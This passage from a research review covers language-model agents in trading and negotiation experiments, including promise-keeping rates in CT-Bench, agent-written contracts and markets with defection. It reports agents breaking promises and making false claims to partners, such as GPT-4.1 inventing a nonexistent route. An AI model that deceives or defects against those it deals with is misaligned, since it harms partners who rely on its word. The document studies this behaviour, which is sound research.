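In the simpler version of CT-Bench, a player can propose a trade before it moves, and if the other player accepts, they exchange the chips immediately. The first three columns of results in the table come from this version, and the last three come from a version with promises. Joint reward is the sum of the two players' scores, as a percentage of the maximum of 140. "Both better off" covers only the asymmetric boards.

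| Model | Swaps: joint reward | Swaps: both finished | Swaps: both better off | Promises: joint reward | Promises: both finished | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 54% | 7% | 72% | 43% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 53% | 10% | 91% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 84% | 42% | 97% | 95% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86% | 78% | 15% | 84% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 70% | 40% | 66% | 44% | 39% |
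| Qwen3-30B | 74% | 51% | 7% | 52% | 26% | 94% |
| Average | 81% | 65% | 20% | 77% | 60% | 32% |

As a baseline, agents that never traded would both cross on the independent boards, only Red would cross on the asymmetric ones, and neither would cross on the rest. Their joint reward would be 50%, and both would finish on 25% of boards. With an average joint reward of 81%, the agents therefore realised about 60% of the possible gains from trade.

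The models lost most of the rest on asymmetric boards, where only Blue needed a trade. On mutually dependent boards, the average joint reward was 93%. If nearly every agent crossed the independent boards, the asymmetric ones must have averaged about 66%, compared with 50% for no trade. Blue would then have crossed only about a third of the time. So the models were much better at finding a swap when both players needed one than when only Blue did.

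Both players ended up better off on 20% of asymmetric boards. For Maverick and Qwen3-235B, the figure was about 40%, with a margin of error of ±16 percentage points because each played only 40 such games.

The Llama models often made trades that brought them no benefit. Wyse and colleagues call these bad trades and see them as a sign of excessive goodwill in agents told to be selfish. Their definition includes any trade that leaves a player's score unchanged when that player could have crossed without trading, so Red makes a bad trade whenever it swaps one chip for one with a Blue that can't cross alone. This is a mistake if the prompt is taken literally, but Red loses nothing and Blue gains 70 points. Most people would probably not object if an agent acting for them did this, though they might wish it had asked for a second chip.

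Other models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined agents' private reasoning in such a setting and found that OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. o3 tended to make its own requests first and share only conditionally, while the agents that did best fulfilled requests first. GPT-4.1 mini rarely reasoned about withholding but still did badly because it lacked competence. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent bargains too hard or loses track of the task.

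### Promises to pay for each other's moves

In the main version of CT-Bench, players promise to supply the chips for a certain number of each other's moves, but they can't hand the chips over in advance. When Blue later tries to enter a red square, the program prompts Red to honour the agreement or refuse. Red may already have received Blue's help by then, which gives it a motive to refuse.

On asymmetric boards, no model in any game left both players better off than they would have been without interacting. The rules partly explain this. Blue can't give Red spare chips to hold, because it can only use its chips to cover moves that Red makes, and Red has little use for blue chips on an all-red route. To reach 75 points, Red would normally have to switch to a route that crosses blue squares, get Blue to cover two of Red's moves, and cover only one of Blue's. This takes more planning than asking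 for two chips instead of one.

But many of these agents did cooperate. Both Maverick players finished on 76 of the 80 boards (95%). Even if all four failures were on the 40 asymmetric boards, Blue must have crossed on 36 of those. For Haiku 4.5, the same reasoning gives at least 25. Red earned nothing by helping in these asymmetric games, although its prompt told it to help only for its own benefit.

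GPT-4.1 failed in the opposite way. Its overall score and its score on mutually dependent boards together imply a joint reward of almost exactly 50% on asymmetric boards, which is what Red earns alone, so its Blue players almost never got across. Wyse and colleagues interpret the lack of mutual benefit as a failure to find selfish reasons to cooperate. That fits GPT-4.1, but not Maverick and Haiku 4.5, which cooperated without a selfish reason and didn't ask for anything in return.

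### Who breaks promises

Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen3-30B broke 94%. These rates include promises that a player couldn't keep because it had run out of the right chips, so some of the defection may have been due to poor planning. Qwen3-30B's joint reward of 52% is barely above the 50% that agents would get by ignoring each other. Haiku 4.5 did better with promises than with ordinary swaps, so a delay between agreement and delivery does little harm to agents that keep their word.

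The board layout can reward defection when both squares next to the goal have the same colour. The player who holds that colour can cross with its partner's chips and then refuse to spend its own on the partner's second-to-last move. These players broke 30% of their promises at that point.

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the mutually dependent boards, where each pairing played 20 games in each order.

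| Red and Blue | Promises Red kept | Promises Blue kept | Red's average score | Blue's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 55 | 41 of 41 | 69.5 | 60.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 54 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B | 6 of 22 | 0 of 31 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 6 of 102 | 34 of 43 | 51.5 | 3.2 |

Haiku 4.5 kept every promise but finished 7 to 9 points behind GPT-4.1, which broke about a quarter of its own. Qwen3-30B did much more damage. When it moved first, it used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped giving chips in return. When it moved second, it rejected offers and kept none of its promises, so both players usually failed. Although it was the weaker model, it took far more from GPT-4.1 than it gave. Defecting brought a large benefit only after a player had received help, and GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to have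 protected itself by making its help conditional on getting chips in return.

In theory, selfish players who look ahead should never keep their promises in a game like this. They have no reason to keep the last promise because nothing follows it, which removes the reason to keep the one before, and so on back to the start. Kraus (2016), in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, reports that programs built on this reasoning usually failed to reach the goal when they played with people.

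People keep many of these promises, but not all. In *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011), students played a two-player version against a program that they believed was a person. Students in Lebanon delivered 92% of the benefit they had promised, and students in the United States 65%. In Lebanon, players who needed help to cross delivered 87%, compared with 94% for players who didn't. In the United States, the figures were 51% and 78%. The comparison with language models is loose because the study measured points delivered rather than promises kept, and because the students received a fixed payment whatever they scored and weren't told to be selfish. Still, the range among the six models is far wider than the gap between the two countries.

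### Contracts that the agents write themselves

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. They had up to eight turns to agree, and they agreed in 86% of games. Haiku 4.5 was the most reluctant, at 67%. The rest of the game continued as before, with the contract added on top. There were three types:

- In a coded trading contract, the agents decide square by square who will pay for whom. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, turns the agreement into a short structured list, and both agents must approve it. The program then makes the payments automatically. A player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
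- A natural-language trading contract covers the same kind of agreement, but nobody writes a list. Qwen3-235B rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the contract covers it.
- In a points contract, each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points of its own final score if it reaches the goal. The program transfers the points at the end.

| Contract | Swaps: joint reward | Swaps: both better off | Promises: joint reward | Promises: both finished | Promises: both better off |
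|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 20% | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Coded trading | 84% | 17% | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Natural-language trading | 73% | 13% | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 82% | 26% | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Coded trading contracts worked best, and they helped most where players could otherwise break their promises. In ordinary swaps, the chips change hands immediately, so there is less for a contract to secure. Nearly all of the improvement came from three models. Joint reward rose from 52% to 82% for Qwen3-30B, from 66% to 90% for Qwen3-235B and from 72% to 88% for GPT-4.1, while the other three models changed by no more than two points. When GPT-4.1 opened against Qwen3-30B under such a contract, its average score rose from 0 to 54. Contracts also did well in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better by cooperating. Cooperative AI Foundation's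 *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports average performance of 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without any such mechanism.

On asymmetric boards, coded trading contracts raised the average score of Blue, the weaker side, by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of these contracts, each player supplied chips for the same number of moves, although only Blue needed the help. This is another one-for-one swap, and it leaves Red no better off. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red would have to work out a contract and a new route at the same time to do better, and that models fall back on balanced terms because they can't. A habit of proposing even exchanges, like the one people showed in the chip game with private values, would produce the same contracts.

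### Why plain-language contracts did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract, 46% with natural-language contracts and 79% with coded ones. With ordinary swaps, joint reward on these boards fell from 93% without a contract to 64% with one.

Misreadings by the judge can't explain this, because it made only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved. The natural-language contracts covered 2.6 moves per game on average, about as many as the coded ones. But the two players need four chips from each other in total, so they still had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a natural-language one.

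When a model declined to trade, it cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under a natural-language contract and 74% under a coded one. Wyse and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on natural-language contracts. One plausible reason is that gaps are easier to see in a list of squares than in a long conversation full of abandoned offers, which can leave the impression that everything is settled. Wyse and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by giving the agents a plain-English summary. The natural-language result is also less stable than the others. When GPT-4.1 played five games per board instead of one, the share of natural-language games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points.

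In CT-Bench, the program carries out the contract once the judge has read it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents that had to carry out their contracts themselves broke them when it was convenient. They also negotiated worse contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. The agents defected less when the prompt forbade it or when they had the prospect of further dealings, but this often substantially reduced their earnings.

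### One-sided points contracts

A points contract makes it much easier for Red to get something in return for its help, because Red doesn't have to change its route. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was to receive points. For the two Qwen models, it was 74%.

In one example, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiate over a single red chip. Red asks for 20 points if Blue finishes and offers none in return. Blue calls this steep for one chip and offers 5. Red comes down to 18. Blue asks to lower it to 15 but says in the same message that it would accept 18, so Red insists on 18.

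Wyse and colleagues present this as a success for aggressive bargaining, and it is, but it divides the gains less harshly than that suggests. If the players then swap one chip for one, Red finishes with 88 points and Blue with 52. Blue would have had nothing without the deal, so it keeps 52 of the 70 points gained, or 74%. Because each transfer is limited to 20 points, a points contract combined with an even swap can never give Red more than 29% of the gain. Although the terms of these contracts are one-sided, they bring the outcome closer to equal gains than an even swap alone does.

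Points contracts often failed for a different reason. They give Red a motive to help but don't oblige it to, and the agents still have to arrange the help afterwards. In the version with promises, GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game, but judging by its scores, Blue still almost never crossed on asymmetric boards. Its Red players had negotiated an average net payment of about 13 points, and would have given up 5 to cover one of Blue's moves. Refusing that trade went against Red's own interest, so the agents were probably failing to connect the contract with their later decisions.

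### Threats, fairness and false claims

Wyse and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the agents' arguments into ten tactics. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its contract negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. The Llama models told the other player "you need me more" in only 17.5% of their contract negotiations, compared with 54% for the rest. This matches the Llama models' willingness to make trades that brought them nothing.

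The researchers then compared tactics by net points, the points a player would receive under a points contract minus the points it would give. On asymmetric boards, Red averaged a net gain of 7.4 points when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Deadline pressure was associated with an average net gain of 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards and usually with a net loss on asymmetric ones.

It isn't clear that the ultimatums themselves earned the 7.4 points. Red can credibly walk away on these boards, and an agent that notices this may both issue an ultimatum and get good terms by other means. GPT-4.1's Red players averaged 13 points across all their tactics, which is higher. Speaking first also seems to help, since Red always opened the negotiation and secured around 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where it had no advantage.

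Red bargained more successfully when it had information about the other side. When the researchers hid each GPT-4.1 player's position, chips and best route from the other, Red's net payment on asymmetric boards fell from 12.9 points to 5.1. On mutually dependent boards, the agents agreed on an equal number of squares in 95% of trading contracts with this information hidden and 70% with it visible, though the difference was not statistically significant. Erdogan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in several newer models, which bargained harder once they knew the other side's exact values.

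Some of the arguments were false. In one game, Haiku 4.5 warned its partner that the partner would score zero without a deal, but the board was independent and the partner could cross alone. In another, on a mutually dependent board, a Blue player run by GPT-4.1 claimed that it could reach the goal without red chips by a longer route, which did not exist. The Red player could see the whole board, but it agreed that Blue didn't need its help and offered an extra green chip. The two eventually settled on three payments each way, so the false claim did not get Blue better than even terms.

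## A market where every agent makes one good and needs two others

In the experiments so far, agents received a stock of goods and only had to decide what to exchange. In a market with production, an agent also has to decide what to make before it knows whether anyone will take it, and it loses out if a partner doesn't deliver.

### Apples and bananas in 2022

Before language-model agents were common, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind built a market of this kind in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained the agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, without language or any prior concept of trade. The study is now dated, but the researchers tracked exchange ratios closely and tested which conditions lead agents to trade.

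Ten agents moved around a grid of fruit trees. Five of them harvested apples easily but earned 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. The other five had the reverse skills and rewards. An agent trying to harvest the fruit it preferred had only a 5% chance of success at each step. To trade, it displayed an offer of up to three apples for up to three bananas, or the other way round. The program swapped the fruit when two nearby agents had compatible offers.

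Every ratio within these limits benefits both sides. Even at three apples for one banana, an apple grower gives up 3 points and gets 8. When both kinds of tree were equally common, the agents started with one-for-one swaps, moved to two-for-two, briefly favoured three apples for two bananas, and settled on three-for-three. The final ratio was the same as the first, but each side now gained 21 points per swap instead of 7. When apple trees were twice as common, the agents settled on three apples for two bananas, so the apple grower gained 13 points per swap and the banana grower gained 22.

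The program gave priority to generous offers, so an agent could trade sooner by undercutting its neighbours. Johanson and colleagues also tried a version in which two offers had to match exactly. In that version, agents kept trading one-for-one when the trees were equally common, and in other runs the ratio no longer reliably followed supply. An agent could trade at a different ratio only if a partner made the same change. Agents with no sense of fairness can therefore keep trading one-for-one simply because the others do.

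In another version, agents could accept a displayed offer directly. In all 14 runs, one group ended up making all the offers while the other only accepted, and the average ratio favoured the group that made the offers.

When the agents could trade only by dropping fruit on the ground or giving it to a neighbour, they never learned to trade and soon stopped using those actions. An agent that gave first usually got nothing back, so it had no reason to give again. They learned to trade only when the program swapped both goods at once.

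### What a unit costs and what it earns

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put language-model agents in a market where a partner can keep the goods and deliver nothing. The market has 18 agents, all run by DeepSeek-V3, which was an old model by late 2026. Six agents specialise in each of three goods, A, B and C. An agent can make only its own good, at a cost of 1 per unit. It gains 3 for each unit of the other two goods that it consumes and nothing for consuming its own. The market runs for 200 rounds.

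An agent that makes two units and swaps one for each of the goods it needs earns

$$3 + 3 - 2 \times 1 = 4.$$

An agent that never trades loses 1 for every unit it makes. An agent that makes $x$ units and exchanges them for $y$ units of the goods it needs gains $3y - x$. Both sides therefore gain at any rate between one-for-three and three-for-one. Agents can keep gaining by trading more than the two units in the example, because every unit of a needed good is worth the same.

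Once an agent has made its goods, the production cost no longer matters. The agent can use them only for trade, and they spoil. At the start of each round, the program removes 20% of each agent's stock and rounds down what remains, so five units become four, two become one, and a single unit disappears. Suppose an agent has two unsold units late in a round, and a neighbour offers one unit of a good it needs for both. Accepting brings 3. Refusing leaves one unit for the next round, which saves a production cost of 1. An agent with unsold stock should therefore accept terms that would not have made the goods worth producing.

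The incentive to defect is weaker here than it appears. Suppose A and B have each made one unit, and A proposes a swap. The table shows what each agent earns after subtracting the cost of production.

| B's response | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers its unit | 2 | 2 |
| Refuses, and both units spoil | −1 | −1 |
| Takes A's unit and lets its own spoil | −1 | 2 |
| Takes A's unit without having made one | −1 | 3 |
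| Takes A's unit and swaps its own with someone else | −1 | 5 |

If B defects, A loses 3 compared with an honest swap. B gains only if it saved the cost of making a unit or finds another taker for the one it kept. Defection is therefore not always tempting in the short term, contrary to Ng and Shen's description.

### One round of trading

Each agent can trade and exchange private messages only with its seven to nine neighbours, but it can also broadcast messages to everyone. For each good an agent needs, at least three of its neighbours make it. The network normally stays the same throughout a run, so agents deal with the same partners repeatedly.

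After spoilage, each agent sees its own stock and earnings, the average exchange rates of the last five rounds, its messages and any pending offers. It also sees how often each past partner has traded and defected, with details of the last five rounds. It does not see other agents' stocks or private conversations.

The prompt describes the agent as self-interested, with no loyalty to others and no obligation to cooperate. Its instructions are to maximise its own total and disregard fairness and the health of the market. The agent first reasons about what it needs, whom it can trust and how much to make. It then produces goods, sends messages and proposes trades. For each trade, it names a neighbour, the goods it offers and the goods it wants in return.

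The neighbour can accept the offer, in which case both sides deliver; reject it, in which case nothing changes hands; or defect, taking the offered goods and delivering nothing. The prompt lists all three replies with their immediate results, so an agent doesn't have to discover that cheating is possible. At the end of the round, the agents consume the goods they need.

### How often agents accept

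Ng and Shen do not report how often agents accepted or rejected ordinary swaps, or the exchange ratios at which agents traded, although the program calculated average rates and showed them to the agents every round. They give the gain from a successful mediated trade as 2 for each agent, which is what swapping one unit for one unit would bring.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapted Shape Factory, a similar market with money in which each agent makes one shape cheaply and receives orders for other shapes. With an ordinary prompt, agents run by GPT-5.5 accepted 13.6% of offers, and agents run by Claude 4.6 Sonnet accepted 36.8%. In groups of ten, the rates were 24.3% and 59.5%. The GPT-5.5 agents still finished richer in both settings, averaging 335 against 285 in the first and 395 against 332 in the second. A low acceptance rate can therefore go with good results, perhaps because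 the agents turn down poor offers or save money by buying less.

Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt based on research into how teams maintain a shared understanding. It raised Claude's acceptance rate to 66.7% in the first setting and 80.1% in groups of ten. Earnings rose much less, from 285 to 305 and from 332 to 341, respectively. The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise.

### Eight sets of rules

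Ng and Shen ran their market once under each of eight sets of rules. They also added agents programmed to always defect, with four joining after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were programmed defectors. The table gives the average utility of the original 18 agents, added up over the rounds shown.

| Rules | What they add | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
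|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes trades that both sides hand over to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can drop neighbours and request new ones, and see public reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign delivery terms with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
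| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim can pay 1 to complain and receive 3 if the defector is found guilty | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market worked without formal rules. With communication only, agents earned about 6 per round, equivalent to three clean one-for-one swaps. Their earnings fell by only 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50, when almost half the agents were defectors. This counts against Ng and Shen's premise that self-interested agents need formal rules to keep cooperation from collapsing. But their baseline already includes long-term partners and a reliable record of who has cheated, which may be enough to sustain cooperation.

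Most of the ranking was in place before any programmed defectors arrived. In the first 50 rounds, mediation was ahead of changing partners, and complaints and sanctions were far behind. So the differences mostly reflect how the rules affected trade among ordinary agents, or chance, since each set of rules was run only once.

Ng and Shen blame the poor result for sanctions on free-riding, with each agent leaving others to give up points to punish. That can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the market with sanctions should have earned about as much as the market with communication only, but it earned 43% less. Agents may have punished each other too often, since each sanction destroys 4 points in total, or the threat of punishment may have discouraged them from trading.

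Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from complaining, which is also odd. A guilty defector pays 5, and a false complaint costs the complainant 2 on top of the fee of 1. A victim should therefore complain whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%, and genuine victims should usually win because the judge checks a public record of trades. If the fee and the risk of a fine did deter genuine victims, those victims gave up compensation they could have had.

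Reputation scores change slowly. They start at 1, and each new score is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result, which counts as 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. An agent with a perfect score has to defect seven times in a row to fall below 0.5. Newly added defectors also start with a perfect score. But the market with scores was already behind in the first 50 rounds, so this cannot fully explain its disadvantage.

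Changing partners did much better, although it included the same kind of scores. Being able to drop a bad neighbour may have mattered more than having the scores. Governance also did slightly better than communication alone. Its regulator looks for frequent defection, repeated cheating of the same partner, low production and too few completed trades. It starts with a warning, then imposes fines that rise from 2 to 6, and finally suspends an agent for three rounds. Earnings were most equal under governance, with a Gini coefficient of 0.068 compared with 0.221 under mediation. These coefficients compare agents' earnings over the whole run, so they don't show whether individual swaps were fair.

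### How the mediator works

At the start of the run, each agent proposes a rule for the mediator, then votes for as many of the proposals as it likes. A rule specifies what the mediator does when both sides of a trade delegate to it and when only one does. The mediator can carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference if the two sides have named different quantities, or cancel the trade. For example, a rule might carry out the trade if both sides delegate and cancel it if only one does.

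The agents then decide separately for each trade whether to delegate. If both do and the rule is to carry out the trade, the mediator exchanges the goods simultaneously, so neither side can cheat. Under the example rule, if only one agent delegates, the trade is cancelled and both keep their goods. Mediation is free and takes a single action.

Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Ng and Shen report no defections in the rest, and suggest that the option of safe exchange discouraged cheating even when agents did not use it. Alternatively, agents may have sent risky trades to the mediator and dealt directly with partners they trusted. The prompt encouraged this. It described delegation as the agent's strongest tool against defection and recommended it for partners with a bad record. Good advice in the prompt may therefore explain part of mediation's success.

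Ng and Shen also argue that mediation did well because its simplicity allowed more trade, but their figures support this only in comparison with contracts. Agents made 12,563 trades with communication only, 8,330 with mediation and 2,717 with contracts. The original agents' total utility divided by the number of trades was about 1.7 with communication only and 3.4 with mediation. A clean one-for-one swap is worth 4 to the two sides combined. Mediation therefore seems to have done better by reducing losses per trade, either because partners delivered more often or because agents wasted fewer goods.

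When Ng and Shen added agents designed to disrupt the mediated market, honest agents' utility fell by up to 13.3%, but the market kept working.

### Why contracts did worse than in other games

Under the contract rules, agents proposed 4,817 contracts. They rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and 3,330 came due. One side breached 708 of the contracts that came due (21.3%), so a little over half of all proposed contracts were carried out.

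The penalty should have prevented most deliberate breaches. An agent that keeps one unit it owes and swaps it one-for-one elsewhere earns 3, half the penalty of 6. Many breaches probably came from the programmed defectors, agents that had run out of goods, or contracts for several units. Contracts must often have covered more than one unit, because the agents earned about 7.5 per trade, more than a single one-for-one swap can produce. The agents therefore exchanged more goods than the small number of trades suggests.

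Contracts did much better in four simple social dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models averaged 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with mediation and 0.07 with neither, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

A contract in those games is a promise to pay or receive points depending on what the players do. The players choose one contract and then make one decision. In the market, agents have to propose, review, sign and carry out a new contract for each delivery, and they can trade without one. Contracts also helped pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, especially when a program made the payments automatically. They seem to work best when a single agreement covers most of what the agents have to do.

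The two baselines also differ. Without contracts or mediation, the players in Tewolde and colleagues' games make one choice and never meet again. When the same players met repeatedly, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59. It reached only 0.32 when players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's history. Also showing them the history of that partner's earlier partners lowered it to 0.23. Ng and Shen's agents with communication only are closer to the players who met repeatedly, which may be why they traded reasonably well and gained nothing from public reputation scores.

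### Need as a cause of trade

These agents had a strong reason to trade because they couldn't make the goods they needed. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start trading without an assigned market. Six agents held energy, used some of it each day to keep running, and could message each other, hold elections and transfer energy. In one test world with no paid work, the agents sent 76 public messages and 7 private ones but made no transfers.

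That result does not show that agents are reluctant to trade, because they all held the same resource and had nothing different to exchange. A transfer could only have been a gift, a loan or payment for a favour. The agents also weren't short of energy, since all six still had some left when they ran out of permitted model calls and had to stop.

Zhang and Shang then added tasks that earned energy in 12 worlds, using agents run by GPT and DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a small amount for each model call, so an agent that earned nothing would stop within 13 days. Three cybersecurity tasks a day earned 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents made 86 transfers in ten of the worlds and none in the other two. In 34 of the transfers, the recipient had too little energy for the next daily deduction, and 32 of those transfers gave it enough. Some transfers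 were loans that the recipient repaid.

This comparison changes several things at once, because paid work creates energy, makes some agents richer than others and gives them something to compete for. A second comparison better isolates the effect of need. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the work, balances and transfer tool but removed the consequences of running out of energy. Agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered.

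In the four worlds where energy had no consequences, agents stopped transferring it but still bargained over paid tasks, which remained scarce. An elected agent decided who got the tasks, and candidates promised them in return for votes. Agents in these worlds made 36 promises of access to tasks and completed 5 exchanges of a vote for a task.

Agents trade for what they need only if they can't easily make it themselves. In one of Chen and colleagues' groups of ten, an agent stopped trading as the deadline approached and made five different shapes itself, although some cost it more to make. Trading would have been cheaper if it could have found partners in time.

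Johanson and colleagues varied need and self-sufficiency separately. Their agents normally lost points if they went too long without eating. When the researchers removed this penalty, trade almost disappeared, even though it would still have earned the agents much more. Apple growers slowly harvested bananas for themselves instead. When the researchers also prevented them from harvesting bananas, trade returned.

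Part of this effect is specific to agents that learn by trial and error. Hunger gave them a reason to carry spare fruit, and only an agent with spare fruit could discover trade by accident. Language models already know what trade is, so they may need less incentive to start trading. Ng and Shen's market doesn't test this, because its agents could not make the goods they needed, even at a higher cost.

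## Exchanges by agents that stand in for human subjects

Some researchers use language-model agents in place of human participants, partly because they can choose the agents' personalities and rerun the same game. Two 2025 studies do this in games that involve barter. Both give the agents detailed instructions about what kind of trader to be, so it is hard to tell how much of the trading behavior comes from the model rather than the prompt.

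### Homans' theory and the value of a balanced set

In 1958 the sociologist George Homans described social life as a form of exchange, in which people give each other goods, help or approval for as long as they benefit. According to his theory, people repeat what has brought them rewards, especially in situations that resemble earlier successes, and they try harder for larger rewards. They value a reward less when they have recently had a lot of it. They get angry when they receive less than they expected and are pleased when they receive more. When they choose between actions, they consider both what each would bring and how likely it is to work.

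Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, tested whether agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, behave this way. Three agents traded resources A, B and C for ten rounds. Each started with 5 units of every resource and received 15 more of its own resource each round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4 points, and a set of all three 9 points, or 3 points per unit.

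An agent that never trades ends up with 155 units of its own resource and 5 of each of the others, worth 195 points. If all three agents swap five units for five with both partners in every round, each ends up with 55 complete sets, worth 495 points. Because the agents are in identical positions, equal swaps produce the largest total and divide it equally. The paper's example swaps, two for two and five for five, therefore can't show whether the agents cared about fairness.

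In each round the agents negotiate in public, then each decides separately how much of the promised amount to hand over. If all three agree in the first round to swap five for five with both partners, and all deliver, each holds goods worth 90 points. If one hands over nothing while the others deliver, it finishes the round with 100 and the other two with 65 each. Cheating earns it 10 points, while a full round of trade is worth 30, so defection is less tempting than it looks, as in the production market. A selfish agent that expects its partners to retaliate should keep its word until the last round.

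### How far the agents kept their promises

After each round, a prompt has the agent update its beliefs (what it is short of and who keeps promises), its desires (a main goal and a backup) and its intentions (the next trade to propose). This structure, called belief-desire-intention, comes from older research on software agents. The agent also rates its feelings towards each partner from 1 to 5. Each agent has a social orientation, either "proself" (told to maximise its own results) or "prosocial" (told to look for mutual benefit).

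Prosocial agents mostly delivered exactly what they had promised. Proself agents broke their promises much more often, usually by delivering too little. Wang and colleagues plotted the deliveries but did not give an overall rate. The proself agents also ended up with fewer points, averaging 300 compared with 343 for the prosocial agents. If these runs had the same length and starting stocks as the main experiment, the proself agents realised about 35% of the possible gains from trade and the prosocial agents about 49%.

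The proself agents may have been acting out a selfish character instead of working out what was best for them, since cheating gains them so little in this game. But the 43-point difference is not very reliable. Each experiment had only five runs, so each average probably covers 15 agents, which would make the difference only about 1.2 times its standard error. The comparison also seems to be between groups in which everyone had the same orientation, so it doesn't show how a selfish agent would do among cooperative ones.

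The median value per exchange rose from 3.8 in the early trades to 6.0 later. Wang and colleagues also describe an endgame in which the agents traded less and broke more promises, but they base this on a single run. Across all runs, the median value was highest in the final rounds, at 6.5. They cite Theodor Adorno's essay on Samuel Beckett's play *Endgame* for an "endgame effect", but the essay is not evidence of how people trade in final rounds.

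### Trust, scarcity and what the prompt recommends

The next table shows how often agents accepted offers depending on how much of the resource they already had, and how much they changed their later trading after a partner delivered less than promised. Wang and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-4o and with OLMo 2, a small open model.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
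| Acceptance when the resource was scarce | 70% | 57% | 31% |
| Acceptance when it was abundant | 23% | 47% | 21% |
| Later trade after a small breach | −33% | −5% | −14% |
| Later trade after a medium breach | −65% | −6% | −14% |
| Later trade after a large breach | −97% | −20% | −47% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents confirm Homans' theory, but the prompts already contain much of what the theory predicts. The prompts recommend small trades with new partners and larger ones later, trades of only one or two units with a partner that has broken a promise, and no further trades after repeated failures. They also mention that betrayal is more common near the end of a game. When Claude traded less with partners that had cheated, it was following the prompt, and Wang and colleagues had chosen Claude because it was good at following instructions.

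The scoring rule explains much of the effect of scarcity. An extra unit of a scarce resource can complete a set, while an extra unit of an abundant one may add only 1 point. An agent that could add up its points would behave this way even if it had no general tendency to value rewards less as it received more of them.

GPT-4o is the more informative case because it departed from both the prompt and the theory. It kept about 80% of its trade with partners that had seriously cheated it. Its acceptance rate rose from 57% to 66% as resources went from scarce to fairly plentiful, and fell only when they were most abundant. Wang and colleagues also count these results as confirmation, since the rate was lower when resources were most abundant than when they were scarcest. A better reading is that models differ a lot in how strongly they react to a broken promise, even under similar advice.

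### The comparison with three students

Wang and colleagues compared the agents directly with people only on whether trade recovers after a serious breach. Three graduate students each played with two agents that the researchers had programmed to withhold everything they promised in round 10. In parallel games, a third agent took the student's place. In both sets of games, trade fluctuated over the next ten rounds but did not collapse.

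Three people are too few to establish that the agents react as humans do. The students also had the same kind of partner as the agents they were compared with, and how much anyone trades depends on what their partners offer. All of them could get the other two resources only by trading, so almost any trader that wanted points would have traded again, whatever it felt about the betrayal. The chip game gives much stronger evidence about how models and people differ.

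### Trading in Port of Mars

*Keeping Up Shared Infrastructure on a Port of Mars* (Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao, 2020) introduced Port of Mars, a card game for experiments. Its five roles are residents of the first human settlement on Mars. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, played all five.

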